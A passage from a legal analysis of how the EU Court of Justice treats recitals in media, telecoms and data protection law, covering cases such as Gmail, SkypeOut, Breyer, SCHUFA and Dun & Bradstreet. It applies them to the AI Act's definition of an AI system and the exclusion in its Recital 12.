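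The Court did not rely on the rest of that sentence in the recital, under which the definition should include "audiovisual commercial communication". The article itself counted commercial images only if they accompanied or formed part of a programme, in return for payment or for self-promotion, so Peugeot could not use the recital's words to bring advertisements in general within the definition. The videos on Peugeot's channel were independent of one another, so none was attached to a programme. Peugeot then argued that only the images at the beginning and end of its video were advertising and that the rest was the programme. The Court found this artificial because the whole video was promotional.

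In the two media cases, the Court separated a video page from a newspaper because people could use the page without the newspaper, but it refused to separate the opening and closing seconds of a short advertisement from the rest. On that basis, a fraud model that writes its own report for the welfare office's staff resembles the video page, while a score that feeds into the office's refusal resembles the opening seconds of the advertisement.

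Peugeot also invoked equal treatment, the principle that had won the air passengers their compensation. It complained that the law treated its videos differently from programmes without an advertising purpose, contrary to the freedom of expression and information. The Court replied that the two were not comparable because their aims differed. In *Sturgeon* the judges had compared passengers by the harm they suffered, whereas here they compared videos by the criterion in the definition. The refused applicant would want a comparison by harm. If the comparison followed the definition instead, the office could say that a hand-written program and a trained model are not comparable because only the model infers.

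Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed Peugeot's appeal, according to IRIS Merlin, a database of media law. In both media cases the Court of Justice chose the reading that stopped a company from avoiding regulation, which New Media Online had tried to do by staying outside the definition and Peugeot by falling within it.

### The media directive after 2018

Parliament and the Council revised the directive in November 2018, through Directive 2018/1808. They put the Court's approach to newspaper videos into the definition, which now covers a service if the principal purpose of the service, or of a "dissociable section" of it, is to provide programmes. They also specified that a programme can be of any length and dropped the requirement that it be comparable to television. In the new preamble, they gave stand-alone video sections of online newspapers as an example of what the definition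 can cover.

Katsirea had predicted that there would be little room to keep Recital 28 after the judgment. The legislator never formally deleted it, because the 2018 directive amended the articles and left the old recitals unchanged. Anyone who reads only the 2010 recitals will still find that electronic newspapers should be outside the directive's scope. The binding definition now in force contradicts this for any newspaper with a stand-alone video section.

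### Does Gmail convey signals?

In telecommunications law, the Framework Directive of 2002 defined an "electronic communications service" as a service, normally provided for remuneration, that "consists wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals" on electronic communications networks. Conveying signals means carrying data from one point to another, as a telephone company or an internet access provider does. Companies that provided such services might have to notify the national regulator and comply with sector rules that other online businesses did not face.

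In recital 10, the legislator explained that voice telephony and "electronic mail conveyance services" were covered, but that most online activities were not, because they did not consist wholly or mainly in conveying signals. It added that one company could offer both covered services, such as internet access, and uncovered ones, such as web content.

In July 2012 Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, required Google to notify it of the Gmail service, and the Administrative Court of Cologne agreed. Google appealed, arguing that Gmail transmits no signals and that users do not pay for it, according to Elvinger Hoss' *Developments of the CJEU on the concept of "electronic communications service"*. Recital 10 seemed to favour the regulator, since most people would say that Gmail conveys electronic mail. The appeal court in North Rhine-Westphalia referred the question to the Court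 of Justice in 2018.

The Court of Justice ruled for Google on 13 June 2019. Bird & Bird's *The Gmail judgment of the Court of Justice* explains that the judges accepted that Google is involved in conveying signals when its users send and receive messages. But the service also had to consist wholly or mainly of conveying signals, and it did not. According to Lexgo's *Gmail not a telecom operator under EU law*, the Court attributed the conveyance essentially to the internet access providers at each end and the operators of the networks that make up the open internet. Google also had its own networks and might have to register for those, but the law firm Wiggin notes that this did not make all its web services telecommunications services.

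The mention of e-mail in Recital 10 therefore did not bring Gmail into the definition. The recital and the judgment are compatible if "electronic mail conveyance services" means businesses that mainly carry e-mail across networks, rather than those that mainly provide a mailbox in a browser. On that reading, the recital illustrates the article's test and adds no category to it. Similarly, Recital 28 of the media directive had been unable to exclude from the definition a service that met the article's test.

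The Court has been more willing to cite Recital 10 when it agrees with the article. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case on the retention of communications data, the Court held that internet access is an electronic communications service, "as is confirmed by recital 10". In the same paragraph, the Court also treats webmail as consisting wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals, and cites the Gmail judgment, which had reached the opposite conclusion. The Court does not explain the change there, and it looks like a mistake.

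### Why SkypeOut was different

Eight days before the Gmail ruling, the Court had decided that SkypeOut was covered. SkypeOut let users call landline and mobile numbers from an internet-connected computer or phone for a fee. In 2016 the Belgian regulator fined Skype Communications €223,454 for offering the service without notification, according to Eubelius' *SkypeOut is subject to the Electronic Communications Act*. Skype challenged the fine before the Brussels Court of Appeal, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

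Skype did not own the telephone networks that delivered the calls, but the Court had already held in *UPC DTH* (2014) that ownership does not matter. IPPT's *SkypeOut is an electronic communications service* quotes the test from that judgment, which is whether the provider is responsible to its end-users for transmitting the signal that supplies the service they subscribed to. Skype had agreements with telephone companies to carry the calls, and its customers paid Skype for the calls. It had therefore taken on responsibility for transmitting them. Google had taken on no such responsibility for the internet connections that carry Gmail messages.

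Skype pointed out that its software did much more than call telephone numbers. The Court agreed that the software provided "a bundle of services", as quoted in the National Law Review. Some of these, such as screen sharing, instant messaging and file sharing, were not electronic communications services. But the Court assessed SkypeOut separately, as it had assessed the newspaper's video page. Companies therefore cannot usually avoid the rules for a regulated function by packaging it with unregulated ones.

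The line between Gmail and SkypeOut is legally defensible but hard to explain to users. A person could use a regulated service to call a friend's telephone through Skype, then an unregulated one to send that friend an instant message from the same program. The Court also limited its answer on Gmail to webmail whose provider does not supply internet access, so an e-mail account that comes with a broadband subscription might be treated differently from an almost identical Gmail account.

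The Court could have tried to avoid this by reading the definition in light of consumer protection, as it had done in the newspaper case. But in that case, the words "principal purpose" left it free to decide which service to examine. In the telecommunications cases, the words "wholly or mainly" required it to compare the provider's role with that of others, and Google's share of carrying the signals was too small. This result favours the welfare office, because "infers" is also a technical criterion. The office's program may affect an applicant exactly as a trained model would, but the Gmail ruling suggests that similar effects do not make up for failing to meet such a criterion.

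### The Code catches up

The Court decided both cases in June 2019 under the old definition, although the legislator had already adopted a new one. The European Electronic Communications Code, Directive 2018/1972, dates from December 2018, but the old directive remained in force until 21 December 2020. The German appeal court ruled for Google on 5 February 2020, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2020). The definition Google had relied on expired less than eleven months later.

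The Code added "interpersonal communications services" to the definition. These services let a limited number of people exchange information directly and interactively, and the participants decide who receives it. E-mail, internet calls and messaging fit this description, whoever carries the signals. The legislator wrote in the preamble that people increasingly use these online services instead of telephone calls and text messages, and that they need equal protection when services are functionally equivalent. Kate McKenna of the law firm Matheson and her co-author expected the Code to cover Gmail and Skype.

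The old signals test still applies to other services. Davis Wright Tremaine (2019), an American law firm, noted that it was still unclear when a non-interpersonal online service might qualify by taking part in conveying signals. Disputes about the test may therefore continue, though they should no longer concern webmail.

The Code also contains an exclusion that serves the same purpose as Recital 12. A service is not an interpersonal communications service if it enables people to communicate only as a minor feature intrinsically linked to another service. The legislator put this exclusion in the definition itself and gave an example in the preamble, the chat channel in an online game. A games company could therefore rely on the exclusion in court without facing the objection that it appears only in a recital.

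The drafters of the Code were less careful about payment. Google had argued that Gmail was free to its users, and the Court did not need to decide whether that mattered. The Code's definition still requires a service "normally provided for remuneration", and the legislator explained in a recital, not in the definition, that personal data can count as remuneration. A provider that wants to escape the Code could therefore argue that the recital stretches the word too far, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give the recital.

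## Data protection: recitals on anonymous data, credit scores and explanations

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's general law on how companies and public bodies handle information about people. Some of its 173 recitals cover matters that a reader would expect to find in its 99 articles. Recital 26 states that the law's principles should not apply to anonymous information, Recital 63 gives a purpose for the right to see one's own data, and Recital 71 mentions an explanation for people affected by automated decisions. Between 2016 and 2025, the Court of Justice had to decide how much legal weight to give these passages or their counterparts in related laws.

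### When is a visitor identifiable?

The GDPR covers personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as any information relating to "an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone can identify them "directly or indirectly". Recital 26 excludes anonymous information and no article does, so it is a scope-limiting recital, like Recital 12 of the AI Act. The exclusion adds little, however, because anonymous information already falls outside Article 4(1). The recital matters more for its test of identifiability, which takes account of all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone, either by the controller (the company or authority that decides why and how to process the data) or by another person.

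The Court first relied on this test under the GDPR's predecessor, Directive 95/46, whose Recital 26 contained an earlier version. Patrick Breyer, a German politician and privacy campaigner, had visited websites run by federal institutions. Most of these sites logged the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies a computer on the internet), along with the page, the search terms and the time, to fend off attacks and help prosecute hackers. Breyer had a dynamic address, which changes with each connection, so only his internet provider could tell whose it was. He asked the German courts to stop the state from keeping it after his visit.

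German scholars disagreed about what "identifiable" means. On the objective view, an IP address is personal data for everyone if anyone, such as the internet provider, can link it to a name. On the relative view, it is personal data for the provider but not for a website operator that could find the name only with disproportionate effort. Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred the question to the Court of Justice.

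In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the Court started with the article, where the word "indirectly" suggested that information can be personal data even if it does not identify anyone by itself. The recital mentioned means that the controller or "any other person" might use, and the Court inferred from this that one person need not hold all the identifying information. It then applied the recital's test to the German websites. It held that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits the identification, or if identification would take so much time, cost and labour that the risk of it is insignificant.

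German law did not let internet providers give names directly to website operators. But after a cyberattack, the state could apparently turn to the competent authority, which could get the name from the provider. The Court thought this was enough, so a dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator that has "the legal means" to identify the visitor with the provider's help.

The recital's test thus became part of the definition. This did not contradict the article, because "identifiable" leaves open who must be able to identify the person and with how much effort. The Court counted information held by other people, as under the objective view, but only if the operator could obtain it, as under the relative view. It applied the test generously, since its reasoning protected every visitor's address even though the state could obtain a name only after an attack.

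### Comments without names

A dispute over a failed Spanish bank showed how far the test could also narrow the definition. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, wrote down the shares of Banco Popular and had the bank sold. It later asked the former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. They first had to prove who they were and what they had owned. In the next phase, 2,855 of them submitted 23,822 comments through an online form.

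The SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, which had valued the effects of the bank's resolution. Each comment carried a random 33-digit code, and only the SRB could link the code to the comment's author. Replacing names with codes and keeping the key separately is called pseudonymisation. Some participants complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that supervises the EU's institutions, because the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The EDPS found a breach. The SRB argued that Deloitte had not received personal data, and in 2023 the General Court annulled the EDPS's decision.

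The case fell under Regulation 2018/1725, the GDPR's counterpart for EU institutions, and courts should interpret the two in the same way. Recital 16 of the Regulation corresponds to Recital 26 of the GDPR. Under the second sentence of Recital 16, pseudonymised data that someone could attribute to a person with additional information "should be considered to be information on an identifiable natural person". The third and fourth sentences set out the test of which means are reasonably likely to be used to identify a person.

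The EDPS relied on the recital's second sentence. It argued that because the SRB held the key, the comments were personal data for everyone. In its oral pleading, the EDPS (2025) called it "totally irrelevant" that Deloitte could not see the registration data, and said the recital's content and structure both supported its position.

The Court of Justice rejected this argument in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The articles define information as personal data only if the person it relates to is identified or identifiable. They define pseudonymisation separately, as a way of processing data that lowers the risk of identification, and the judges found that it was not part of the definition of personal data. They read the recital consistently with that definition, reasoning that if pseudonymised data were always personal data for everybody, the test of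 means in the recital's next sentences would have no practical effect.

So the comments might not have been personal data for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could neither undo the protective measures nor identify the authors in some other way, for example by cross-checking the comments against other information. The Court also noted that some duties in the regulation, such as informing the person concerned, make no sense for a company that cannot find out who that person is.

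The SRB still lost on the main point. When it collected the participants' data, it had to tell them who was likely to receive it, so that they could decide whether to take part. The Court therefore assessed identifiability at that moment and from the point of view of the SRB, which knew all the names. Whether Deloitte could identify the participants later made no difference. The Court set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back for a decision on the SRB's remaining argument.

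The title of Chiara's (2025) case note, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, is an accurate summary of the judgment, with one qualification. If a company passes pseudonymised data to someone who has the means to identify the people concerned, the Court regards the data as personal for both the transfer and the recipient's use of them. A company therefore needs to consider who will receive pseudonymised data before treating them as harmless.

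One sentence in recital 16 brings a category of data within the law, and another excludes anonymous information. The Court applied neither sentence automatically and asked each time whether someone was identifiable. It had treated the recital on electronic newspapers in much the same way in 2015.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed writing a relative test into Article 4(1) itself, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws (tracked in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). Under the addition, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person with the means it was reasonably likely to use, even if another organisation could. According to the privacy association IAPP, the Commission presented the change as taking the Court's case law into account.

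The proposal went further than the judgment in one respect. Under the proposal, information would not have become personal data for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the people concerned. The Court, however, treats the data as personal for the purposes of the transfer to that recipient.

The governments in the Council have resisted the new definition, and IAPP reported that a compromise text dated 20 February 2026 removed it. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In comments collected by the Council in *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France approved of keeping the existing definition as interpreted in the Court's most recent judgments. Poland also welcomed the deletion but remained open to a solution that left the definition unchanged.

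The compromise of 21 May still omitted the Commission's test, and the proposal remained before the Council in June, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market. The commentary expressed doubt that new exemptions would change much while the same authorities interpreted them. If the Council's position prevails, the test of means will stay in a recital and in the judgments that rely on it.

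### A credit score becomes a decision

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises. The article does not define "decision".

A German woman, whom the Court calls OQ, was refused a loan. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA places each person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as the group did. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but invoked trade secrecy to withhold the factors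 and their weights. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner refused to intervene, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice held that a credit score is a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. The Court inferred from the wording of Article 22(1) that "decision" covers acts that have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way. It read recital 71 as confirming this broad meaning, because the legislator wrote there that a decision "may include a measure" and gave the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court concluded that the term was wide enough to include the calculation of a score. The referring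 court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor, so the effect was significant.

The recital supported a broad meaning of "decision" but did not settle whether a credit score counts as one. Its example is the refusal of credit, which is the lender's act, so SCHUFA could have cited it to show that the decision comes after the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, noted that a score is less clearly a decision than a refusal of credit is, and that on this point the Court relied on the referring court's account of how lenders behaved.

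The stronger argument was that a narrow reading of "decision" would have left a gap in protection. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ this information, although it had designed the method. The bank might have owed it but could not have provided it, because lenders generally do not know how the score works. SCHUFA would also have avoided the conditions that Article 22 attaches to automated decisions, even though its score largely determined the outcome. The Court saw a risk that the rules would be circumvented, as it had when publishers might have hidden video services inside newspaper websites.

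It is odd that, under this reading, whether SCHUFA takes a decision depends on how others use its score. The same score is a decision if one bank follows it almost automatically, but may not be if another treats it as a minor factor.

The Court also used Recital 71 on two other points. It read the recital with Article 22(2) to confirm that automated decisions are lawful only in the cases listed there, having already described Article 22(1) as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. It then used the recital to interpret the "suitable measures" that a national law must contain if it authorises such decisions. The Court said these measures "must include" appropriate statistical procedures, steps to reduce errors and protection against discrimination. It thus turned the recital's "should" into an obligation, although the article supported this only with a very general phrase. Its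 list of required measures left out the explanation that Recital 71 also mentions.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

Under Article 22(3), a person affected by an automated decision based on a contract or consent must at least be able to ask for a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. Recital 71 repeats these safeguards and adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Scholars began to argue about this difference before the GDPR applied.

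In 2016 the Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a right to an explanation of decisions made by algorithms. Their Oxford colleagues Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that this right did not exist, because the GDPR guaranteed only an explanation of how a system works in general, not of a particular decision.

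They first pointed out that the explanation appears in a recital, which is not binding, and that Article 22(3) omits it. They thought the omission was deliberate, because the European Parliament had proposed a right to an explanation in the article itself and the negotiators left it only in the recital. Articles 13 and 14 do require "meaningful information about the logic involved", but around the time a controller obtains the data, before it has decided anything, so the information can only be about the system. Article 15(1)(h) uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so they concluded that it had the same meaning. They accepted that courts might later develop a right to an explanation.

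Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year, arguing that information is meaningful only if it helps a person exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also rejected the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision, because anyone who knows how a system works and what data went into it can usually explain the result. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé reached a similar conclusion by reading the articles on information together with Article 22.

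The question reached the Court because a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic, and in 2019 a federal court found that it had not done so. The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated that her credit standing was very good, despite the refusal. When the City of Vienna declined to enforce the 2019 ruling, CK sued, and the administrative court referred the case.

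In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result in their case. The Court first compared the language versions. Some emphasise that the information must be useful or relevant and others that it must be significant, and the Court treated these meanings as complementary. The Czech and Polish words for "logic" translate as "procedure" and "principles", which supported a broad reading. The Court then considered the context, including the duty in Article 12(1) to provide information in a clear and intelligible form.

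The purpose of the right was probably decisive. People need the information to express their view and contest an automated decision under Article 22(3), and they cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. Selbst and Powles had made much the same argument. The Court cited Recital 71 only after reasoning from this purpose, and concluded from the recital that a person subject to an automated decision "must" have the right to an explanation.

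Wachter and her co-authors were right that Article 22 contains no right to an explanation, and the Court did not claim otherwise. But their narrow reading of Article 15 no longer holds, because the explanation must cover the result as well as the system. The Court did not address their serious argument from the drafting history. A recital can be tactically useful to the side that loses a negotiation. Parliament had failed to get the explanation into the binding article, but nearly nine years after the GDPR's adoption the recital helped the Court find one in a different article.

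The Court also said that an explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. In a case like CK's, it may be enough to say how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed such explanations, known as counterfactual explanations, with the computer scientist Chris Russell soon after their first paper.

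If a credit agency believes that disclosure would reveal its trade secrets, it must submit the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. The Court cited Recital 63, under which the right of access should not adversely affect trade secrets, but protecting them should not lead a controller to refuse all information. The Court therefore found that an Austrian rule that normally denied access if it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

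These judgments could help the applicant whose housing allowance the welfare office refused, whatever "infers" means in the AI Act, because Article 22 of the GDPR covers "automated processing" and does not require inference. If the office's hand-written program refuses applications without real human involvement, the office needs a law that authorises this, and the applicant can demand an explanation under Article 15. But she cannot rely on the separate right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act if the program is not an AI system.

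### A dentist and the purpose of access

Recital 63 had a very different role in a German dispute two years earlier. A patient who suspected that his dentist had made mistakes asked for a free copy of his records so that he could pursue a claim against her. The dentist wanted him to pay the costs, as the German Civil Code provided. Article 15(3) of the GDPR, read with Article 12(5), entitles people to a free first copy of their data. But under the first sentence of Recital 63, people should have access "in order to be aware of, and verify, the lawfulness of the processing". The patient wanted evidence of malpractice instead, so the Federal Court of Justice asked whether he was still entitled to the copy.

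In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of his medical records, even though he wanted them for a purpose not mentioned in recital 63 of the GDPR. The GDPR's articles do not require people to give reasons, and they already allow a controller to charge for further copies and to charge for or refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Court repeated that nobody can use a preamble to depart from a law's provisions. It added that the right of access cannot depend on conditions "which have not been expressly laid down by the EU legislature". Since the legislature also wrote the recital, the Court evidently meant conditions in the articles.

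Yet the Court relied on the next sentence of the same recital, which says that the right includes health data in medical records, such as diagnoses, examination results and doctors' assessments. The Court cited this sentence in support of the patient and copied the list into its formal answer. It also held that the German rule on costs could not stand if its aim was to protect doctors' economic interests, since Articles 12 and 15 already took account of controllers' costs.

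### When the recital prevailed

The recital's success in these cases depended largely on whether an article contained words that it could explain.

| Case | Recital | What the articles contained | Effect of the recital |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breyer* | 26 of Directive 95/46 | "Identifiable", "directly or indirectly" | Its test of means became part of the definition |
| *EDPS v SRB* | 16 of Regulation 2018/1725 | "Identifiable", and a separate definition of pseudonymisation | Its test of means allowed some coded data to fall outside the law for some recipients |
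| *SCHUFA* | 71 of the GDPR | "Decision", without a definition | It confirmed a broad meaning |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | 71 of the GDPR | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | It supported a right to an explanation |
| *FT v DW* | 63 of the GDPR, first sentence | A free first copy, with no duty to give reasons | None |

A competing explanation is that the Court sides with the individual and uses recitals when they help. The Court protected Breyer's IP address, and OQ, CK and the dental patient all won on the main question. The Court's treatment of Recital 63 in the dental case fits this explanation well, because the Court dismissed the sentence that hurt the patient's case and adopted the one that helped it.

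Two judgments count against taking this explanation too far. In *EDPS v SRB* the Court accepted, against the supervisor's arguments, that pseudonymised data can fall outside the law for a recipient that cannot identify anyone. In CK's case it gave weight to the part of Recital 63 that protects companies' trade secrets. That part had support in Article 15(4), under which the right to a copy must not harm "the rights and freedoms of others", whereas the recital's sentence about the purpose of access had no such support. This suggests that the articles did constrain the Court, although its concern for the individual probably made it readier to find support in them for some recitals than for others.

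The closest comparison for Recital 12 of the AI Act is the Court's reading of "identifiable". If "infers" is as open a word, the welfare office could cite *Breyer*, where a recital's test of means became part of the definition. The applicant would answer that this test helped the Court apply the definition to particular facts, whereas Recital 12 excludes a whole class of software in advance. She could add that when the EDPS relied on a recital's sentence about a whole class of data, the Court made the effect of that sentence depend on the definition.

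## The AI Act's definition and the exclusion in Recital 12

Whether "infers" can be read as broadly as "identifiable" depends on the rest of its sentence and on what the legislator wrote about it in the preamble. Lawyers have argued about both since Article 3(1) of the AI Act began to apply on 2 February 2025. The answer matters most for simple systems that make decisions about people, such as the welfare office's program or a bank's credit scorecard.

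The AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidance on the definition. The Commission published a text in February 2025 and adopted the final version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), in July. The Guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. They are still the most detailed official account of the definition in Article 3(1), which the Commission divides into seven elements.

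### Seven elements

| Element of Article 3(1) | Does a system need it? | The welfare office's hand-written program |
|---|---|---|
| "Machine-based" | Yes | Has it |
| "Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Yes, in the Commission's view | Has it, if autonomy means running unattended |
| "May exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | No | Lacks it |
| "For explicit or implicit objectives" | Yes | Has one, to separate eligible from ineligible households |
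| "Infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Yes | Disputed |
| "Such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Yes, but the list is open | Has it, a decision |
| "Can influence physical or virtual environments" | Yes | Has it, since a refusal stops a payment |

Most of these elements exclude very little. The Commission counts hardware, software, quantum computers and even biological computers as machines. An objective can be implicit. Any result that somebody acts on influences an environment.

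Autonomy looks more demanding. Recital 12 describes it as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". But most software runs by itself once someone has started it. In Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, lawyers from the firm Linklaters give the example of Word, which they used to write their article without any ongoing intervention from Microsoft. Elsewhere in the Guidelines, the Commission describes an autonomous system as one whose output no human being has "explicitly and exactly specified". *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) compares these two ideas. If autonomy means running unattended, ordinary software is autonomous too. If it means that no human being specified the output, it is very close to inference. On either view, autonomy does little to separate AI from other software.

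Adaptiveness is optional because the definition says that an AI system "may" exhibit it. A model that its developers stopped training before release can therefore be an AI system. *How to Define an AI System under the AI Act* (Bellon, Capel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a working group on data protection, describes the other six elements as essential and adaptiveness as more of an indicator.

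On the remaining element, inference, *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a system must infer *how* to produce its outputs. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for a machine, can be extremely complex, but on this reading it is not AI because it does not infer how to decide its outputs. A system that decides asylum applications is AI if it learned its method of deciding from data, but not if it applies rules that people wrote for reaching each decision.

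Read literally, the phrase is also a problem for trained models. A spam filter in daily use receives an e-mail and calculates whether it is spam. It does not work out from that e-mail how to recognise spam, because its developers had already trained it to do so on messages that people had labelled. If "the input it receives" meant only the e-mail, Article 3(1) might exclude much of what people call AI. The Commission avoids this result by separating a building phase from a use phase and accepting that an element of the definition may be present in only one of them. Its main support is Recital 12, under which inference also refers to a capability to derive models or algorithms "from inputs or data".

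So the refused applicant should hesitate to argue that Recital 12 has no weight because it is not binding. She may later need to rely on it herself, since it is the clearest evidence that the AI Act covers a model that has stopped learning.

### From a list of techniques to a verb

In April 2021 the Commission proposed a definition of AI that covered software developed with one or more techniques listed in an annex. These were machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical, search and optimisation methods. According to Poretschkin and Naeven, the main criticism was that this definition would have covered many conventional programs. Other critics feared that the list would miss future techniques, or that officials could not update it quickly enough.

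In its compromise text of late 2022, the Council deleted the annex and explained machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches in two recitals. One of them named logistic regression as a machine learning technique. This long-established statistical method estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as a loan default. The Council also wrote in the preamble that a system using only rules defined by humans should not count as AI, and the exclusion in Recital 12 derives from that sentence.

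Parliament's definition of June 2023 covered machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and can generate outputs for some objective. It did not use the verb "infer". Parliament distinguished these systems from simpler software only in the preamble, by their capacity for learning, reasoning or modelling. The welfare office's program would probably have been an AI system under the definition alone.

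The final wording came largely from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, which revised its own definition in November 2023, about a month before Parliament and the Council reached a deal. The negotiators took over its central phrase, on inferring how to generate outputs, almost unchanged. But they moved autonomy and adaptiveness, which the OECD covers in a separate sentence on how AI systems differ in their levels of each. A lawyer could argue from this that autonomy is only a respect in which AI systems vary and was never meant as a condition, and could cite the legislator's wish in Recital 12 to stay close to international definitions. This would matter in few cases, because so few programs lack autonomy in the ordinary sense.

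The drafting history leaves it unclear whether the definition covers simple statistical methods. The final text no longer includes statistical methods as a category, which suggests that the legislator wanted a narrower law. But the Council, which removed the annex, still treated logistic regression as machine learning. The final recital names no individual methods, perhaps because the negotiators changed their minds about regression, or perhaps only because they preferred a text without examples.

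Parliament and the Council could have clarified the definition of an AI system when they amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They rewrote the definition of a "safety component" in Article 3 and added definitions for two sizes of company, but left Article 3(1) unchanged. Little can be inferred from this, since the amendments aimed to simplify the law's application, and reopening the definition would have restarted an old dispute.

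A more informative amendment in the same regulation replaced Article 10(6), which sets data rules for high-risk AI systems "not using techniques involving the training of AI models". A system can therefore be a high-risk AI system even if nobody trained a model for it. Because this wording is in an article, it is binding, and it makes it hard to equate AI with machine learning.

The 2026 regulation also postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and public benefits to 2 December 2027. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028.

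### Recital 12, sentence by sentence

Recital 12 has thirteen sentences in the text that the European Commission reproduces. The first contains only reasons, and the law firm CMS's commentary *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act* points out that two of them, legal certainty and flexibility, are in tension.

The exclusion in Recital 12 is worded differently from the one in the recital on gene editing, where the legislator wrote that the directive itself "should not apply" to certain organisms. Recital 12 instead refers to the definition, which "should be based on key characteristics" of AI and "should not cover" systems that run on rules defined only by people. This can be read as an instruction to the drafters of Article 3(1), who followed it by choosing the verb "infers". On this reading, the exclusion explains the article, and a hand-written program is outside the AI Act because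 it does not infer.

The sentence could also be read as a separate limit, which would exclude a hand-written program even if it did infer. Some of the wording favours this, since Article 3(1) mentions neither rules nor natural persons. But the explanatory reading is safer for the welfare office, because a separate limit would let a recital exclude something an article covers, which the Court refused to allow in *Nilsson*.

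The word "solely" limits the exclusion. If the office's staff wrote every rule except a savings threshold that software calculated from past cases, humans would not have defined all the rules, and the office could no longer rely on this sentence. The program would still not necessarily be an AI system, because it must also infer, and a single calculated threshold may not be enough to count as inference.

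Next, the legislator named the capability to infer as a key characteristic of AI systems and described it in two ways, as "the process of obtaining the outputs" and as a capability to derive models or algorithms. Every program obtains outputs, even the one in a pocket calculator, so the exclusion two sentences earlier makes sense only if a system also needs some capability to derive the model or method it uses.

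The sentence on techniques is harder to reconcile with the exclusion. It names machine learning and also "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", such as expert systems, in which programmers encode specialists' knowledge and a reasoning program applies it to particular cases. The law firm blog Data Protection Report sees a contradiction here, because humans define the rules of an expert system too. Hermanns and colleagues add that one could describe every program ever written as inferring from a symbolic representation of its task. They think the sentence should be read more narrowly, again based on the word "how". They asked some logicians whether a purely logic-based system could infer how to decide, rather than simply decide, and the reactions were sceptical.

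The two sentences can be reconciled. The rules in an expert system state facts about the world, such as that a fever with a certain rash suggests measles, and the reasoning program works out which rules to combine for a given patient. The rules in the welfare office's program state the operations themselves, such as comparing the income with the limit and refusing the claim if the income is too high. The recital's reference to rules that "automatically execute operations" fits the welfare program much better than the expert system.

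This distinction becomes harder to maintain as the number of rules grows. A benefits agency might feed thousands of interlocking rules into a general reasoning program and find that no employee can predict the result. The legal scholar Krönke, whom Hermanns and colleagues cite, considers it an open question how complex a rule-based system must be to count as AI. He would include complex systems because they can be as opaque as a trained model.

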